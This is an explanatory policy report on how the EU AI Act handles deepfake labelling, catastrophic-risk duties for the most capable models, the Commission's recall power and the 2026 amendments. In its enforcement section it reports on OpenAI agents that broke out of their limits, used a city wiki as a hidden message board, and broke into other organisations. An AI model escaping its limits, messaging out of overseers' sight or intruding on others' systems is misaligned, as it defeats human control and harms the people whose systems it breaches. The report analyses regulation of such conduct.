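Britain and the United States have dealt with deepfakes and catastrophic risk in separate laws and bills. The European Union addressed both in its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has taken effect in stages. The Act requires labels on deepfakes and makes developers of the most capable models guard against disasters, including loss of control. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to have such a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, but it had not used that power by early December.

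### Marks and labels

Article 50 sets separate duties for providers, who make an AI tool, and deployers, who use one professionally. Providers must ensure that the images, recordings, videos and text their tools generate carry a machine-readable mark, which software can detect even if people cannot. The European Commission expects these marks to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. A deployer who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial.

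Suppose an advertising agency makes a realistic video of a candidate burning banknotes. The company that provides the video tool must embed the mark, and the agency must tell viewers that the scene is fake. If the video is obviously satire, the agency can make the disclosure without spoiling the joke. The European rule is better drafted on this point than California's AB 2839, which required a label that would have filled the screen in Christopher Kohls's parody.

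The labelling duty is much weaker against people who mean to deceive. The Act exempts purely personal use, so a private individual who makes a fake for fun need not label it. The hidden mark may help more because it does not depend on the user's honesty, except with open-weight models.

Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to comply. They had little time to prepare. Reed Smith's *Always read the label* notes that the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing the Act, finished the code about six weeks before the Commission published its guidelines on 20 July. The duties began less than two weeks later.

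Researchers could measure the effect fairly cheaply by generating 100 images with each of the 20 most popular tools, posting them on several social networks, and counting how many still carried a readable mark. This would show whether the marks survive in practice, but not whether voters take notice of them.

### Duties on the most capable models

The Act sets stricter duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, if they pose a "systemic risk". This means a risk that significantly affects the EU market because of the model's reach or its possible effects on things like public health, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

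That flexibility makes the European threshold less decisive than California's, although any compute threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. The European threshold is also one-tenth of California's, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be well above it but would not be subject to most of SB 53's duties.

Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models and the computers that hold them from attack.

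A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This definition is broader than the International AI Safety Report's, so it might cover agents that break out of their limits but can still be switched off, like OpenAI's in July.

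The part of the Act that deals with catastrophe also covers manipulation, so it may apply to disinformation. A developer may have to assess the danger of a chatbot that persuades voters with inaccurate claims, even though the chatbot produces no deepfake to label.

The code lets each company decide how much risk it will accept. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* criticised this weakness in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations that run critical infrastructure. The article argued that the public had been lucky, because the Commission could not yet enforce the Act, and neither the Act nor its guidance set out how far a company had to reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction.

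The first gap closed in August, but the second remains. Just Security went too far in writing that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model widely. In June the American government took a later version offline with an export-control letter, though the letter's legal basis was doubtful.

### The power to recall a model

The European Commission's *Article 93* gives the text of the recall power. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a provider do any of three things:

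1. comply with its basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation;
2. reduce a systemic risk, if the Commission has evaluated the model and has a "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
3. restrict the model's supply, withdraw it or recall it.

The third measure is the most drastic, so it seems backward that the article does not expressly require an evaluation or a serious concern before the Commission requests it. EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect strong evidence for a recall, but the Act should still state the conditions for one.

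The Commission would normally start with milder steps. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal talks about compliance as the "first tool of choice". The Commission can also request documents, then test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* says the Commission can request access to the source code. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also alert it to a systemic risk. The AI Office may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, which can offer commitments that the Commission makes binding.

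A company usually gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure. But if the matter is urgent, the Commission can impose the measure first and hear the company afterwards, so it could legally act within a day. The company can challenge a measure in the EU's courts, but it must comply in the meantime unless a judge suspends it. Article 93 sets no end date and requires no report to the European Parliament.

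By comparison, the American export letter had Fable 5 offline in less than five hours. The Commission might match that if the company cooperated, but the Act does not require exercises or a direct channel to data centres, as NC12 would. The Act's one explicit off-switch duty, in Article 14, is that people who oversee a "high-risk" AI system, such as one used in hiring or policing, must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. That duty does not apply to general-purpose models as such, and the 2026 amendments postponed it.

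A recall would also apply only to the European market, and it could do little about downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

Although Article 93 uses the word "request", the Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company that earns 20% of its revenue in Europe, a 3% fine equals about 55 days of European sales:

0.03 ÷ 0.20 × 365 ≈ 55.

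A company with staff and offices in Europe would probably still obey, but the fine alone might not be enough to make it give up a successful model. The amendments added a second route that may work better, giving the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also made the underlying model. The office can have such a system withdrawn or recalled and impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies.

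### The first four months of enforcement

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked how developers keep people, or AI, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

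When a journalist asked about OpenAI's runaway agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency had gained access to Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, some progress since the spring.

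OpenAI had also filed an incident report under the Act, about agents that had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. This was much less serious than the Hugging Face break-in, which Californian officials said did not meet their state's threshold for a report. But Cornelißen writes that Regnier would not say when OpenAI's report arrived, and that the company's leaders had reportedly known about the episode for weeks before confirming it publicly.

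In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal questions about models that had broken into other organisations during the summer. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). As of 6 December, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January.

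That was about four and a half months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. This gap is weak evidence about how fast the Commission would act in an emergency, because OpenAI had stopped the agents before the enforcement powers existed.

The Commission may also have trouble showing that the Act applies. Like the American AI Kill Switch Act, it has an exclusion for testing, which covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exclusion applies to the summer's tests. According to Stanciuc, the Commission could respond that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research.

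The text gives that answer some support, since it requires developers to assess risks from a model's *development* as well as its sale and use. The argument is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public in July, than for the research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI never put the research model on the market, so there would be nothing to recall. If the Commission loses on this point, the EU will be able to recall products but will have very little authority over the laboratories where the worst incidents so far have happened.

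### What the 2026 amendments changed

The amendments come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before many of the Act's main rules were due to apply.

| Rules | Original date | Date now | In force in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | Yes, but models released before that date have until August 2027 |
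| Commission's power to fine their developers or have models recalled | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Disclosure of deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Machine-readable marks | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for tools already on the market | Yes |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | No |
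| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | No |

The longest delays affect the high-risk rules, which are meant to prevent present harms such as biased decisions about jobs and loans. Legislators explained that the technical standards were late, that member states had been slow to set up their authorities, and that costs would rise sharply if the original dates were kept. A small company selling software to screen job applications would have had to redesign it in 2026 without knowing what the standards required, and perhaps again once they were published. The complaint that the Act is too burdensome is reasonable for companies like that.

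It has less force for the duties on systemic risk, which fall on a small number of developers, most of them rich and already publishing safety plans. Some in the industry objected to those duties too. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* recalls heavy criticism from parts of the AI sector in the summer of 2025, when the chief executives of dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause. The amendments did not give developers of general-purpose models a pause.

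A coalition of civil-rights groups, including European Digital Rights and Amnesty International, made the opposite complaint. It argued that the amendments delay "key protections", according to Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy*. It also objected that a company that decides its own system is not high-risk can now put less information in the EU's public database. That is a good objection, since outsiders could use the database to find companies that had misclassified their systems.

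### The ban on AI that undresses people

The new ban covers AI that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The Commission had proposed the amendments in November 2025, before the Grok scandal, and legislators added the ban during the negotiations. The ban took effect about eleven months after X introduced Grok's image-editing feature.

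A provider breaks the rule if its system is intended to make such material. It also breaks the rule if it lacks reasonable safeguards and the system can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to produce the material without significant technical changes. This test is easier to apply to a general-purpose chatbot than Britain's offence for toolmakers is, because a regulator only has to show that the abuse was predictable and the safeguards were poor. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

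The AI Office can enforce the ban against Grok whether it runs on X or as a separate chatbot, which avoids the gap in Britain's Online Safety Act.

The ban still has three limits. It excludes partly nude pictures that do not reveal intimate parts, so it would not cover most pictures of women in bikinis. It applies to people who use AI professionally, so a teenager who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photograph would not break the Act, though he might break a criminal law. And if somebody has to retrain an open-weight model before it will make such images, its original developer may not be responsible. Removing a simple filter would presumably not count as a significant technical change, but regulators and courts will have to decide what does.

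### Did the two agendas compete?

The Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, already required disclosure of deepfakes. Member governments and the European Parliament added separate rules for general-purpose models over the next two years.

People on both sides of the dispute over extinction risk had asked for the Act to cover general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, lobbied for this. So did Timnit Gebru and researchers at the AI Now Institute, who argued in April 2023 that leaving these models out would let large companies avoid responsibility for harms already under way. Late that year, the main resistance came from France, Germany and Italy, which preferred self-regulation for the largest models and wanted to protect European developers.

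The pattern of delays seems to give more support to critics of extinction warnings. Rules against biased hiring and policing were delayed by 16 months, while the rules on catastrophic risk began on time. The AI Office also oversaw a code on catastrophic risks that was finished almost a year before its code on marking deepfakes.

But the order of the codes followed the dates in the original Act, which applied the duties on models a year before the high-risk rules. The high-risk rules also need technical standards and working authorities in 27 countries, whereas the Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models itself and can rely on a voluntary code. The standards and authorities would have been late even if nobody had worried about extinction. The amendments also added the ban on sexual images, which shows that legislators could still respond to a vivid present harm while postponing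 other protections. Concern about costs and competitiveness explains the delays better than concern about superintelligence does.

The two kinds of harm could still compete for staff, because the AI Office is now responsible for catastrophic risks, the marking of deepfakes and tools that undress people in images. The amendments call for the office to be adequately resourced. If it published how many people worked on each subject, outsiders could see whether an incident at an AI laboratory took investigators away from cases like Grok's.
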